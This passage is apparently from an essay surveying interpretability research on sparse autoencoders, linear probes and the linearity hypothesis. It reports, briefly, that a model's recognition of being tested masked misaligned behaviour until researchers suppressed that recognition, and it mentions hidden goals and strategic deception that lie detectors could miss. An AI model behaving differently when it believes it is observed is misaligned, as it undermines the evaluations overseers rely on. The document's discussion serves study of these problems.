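The probe relies on linearity, so its success suggests that there is a useful direction for harmful intent, and that the autoencoder's failure concerns sparsity, or at least current ways of imposing it, rather than linearity. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not treat harmful intent as one basic concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended. The autoencoder also helped them find faults in their data, where harmful and harmless requests differed in irrelevant formatting.

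*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports no consistent gain from adding sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to simpler probing methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers recall that promising results kept disappearing when they looked for a strong alternative, although they "really wanted SAEs to win". That preference makes it less likely that they biased the comparison against SAEs.

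Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some components stayed at, or close to, their random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model. They conclude that the usual tests can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful concepts. However, one of the partly random versions could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees from its random starting value. This left it free to learn a good deal, so its success doesn't show that random directions are just as good.

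*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports some favourable results. Latents beat the model's ordinary states by 0.03 to 0.30 points at matching items between the proof language Lean 4 and three others. On seven programming languages, the differences ranged from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.01, and simply comparing text strings worked better than latents on all seven. Sparse methods seem to help with some tasks, but nobody can infer which ones from a low reconstruction error.

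### Hypotheses that researchers can drop

Practitioners can reply that these ideals are hypotheses that experiments can refute. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states both as a single condition, that any state can be built from at most K directions in a fixed set. A convenient hypothesis also need not be crude. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that even if a network stores concepts as directions and reads them out linearly, the number of concepts it can store may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

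Completeness is a requirement on explanations, so no experiment on the bank's model could refute it, whereas linearity is a claim about the network. The circle of weekdays is evidence against the strong version of that claim. Sparsity can be either a requirement or a claim. Researchers may claim that few concepts are active in the network at once, but they may also want few active parts because short lists are easier to read. If the claim turned out to be false, they would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a short list.

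Researchers have revised some of their views. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version of linearity "almost certainly false" for current kinds of language model, but treats linearity as an idealisation and defends linear tools as approximations that work for some concepts. After their tests, Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, the head of the DeepMind team, describes a wider move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

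Lee and colleagues, however, argue that the weak version of linearity is very hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some" concepts they meant. They counted 11 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that many papers relied on it to justify linear tools. Researchers who don't also try non-linear tools can't know whether those would have worked better. Lee and colleagues would require researchers to name the model, layer, concept and data for each claim, and to specify whether the information is merely present or the model also uses it.

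The DeepMind team makes a similar admission about its own work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how low their error was at a given sparsity. The team now thinks this slowed it down, because nobody knew what a lower error would allow them to do. The ideals were testable, but for a time they also defined success, and a measure that assumes sparsity is useful is a poor way to find out that it isn't. The team learned more when it compared autoencoders with simpler methods on outside tasks.

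It now recommends choosing a goal, finding a task that tracks progress towards it, and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The team still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody knew to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

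Tasks can also mislead researchers. The team warns that a lie detector that catches only open admissions could score perfectly and still miss strategic deception. One reader commented that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from curiosity. The team agrees that part of the field should keep doing research driven by curiosity.

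Choosing the goal first resembles Hancox-Li and Kumar's proposal to study people's needs before designing a method. But the DeepMind team takes its goals from its own view of how to make advanced AI safe. Morreale and colleagues object that a few institutions set the agenda for mechanistic interpretability, and choosing better tasks does not by itself let anyone outside those institutions help decide which goals the tasks serve.
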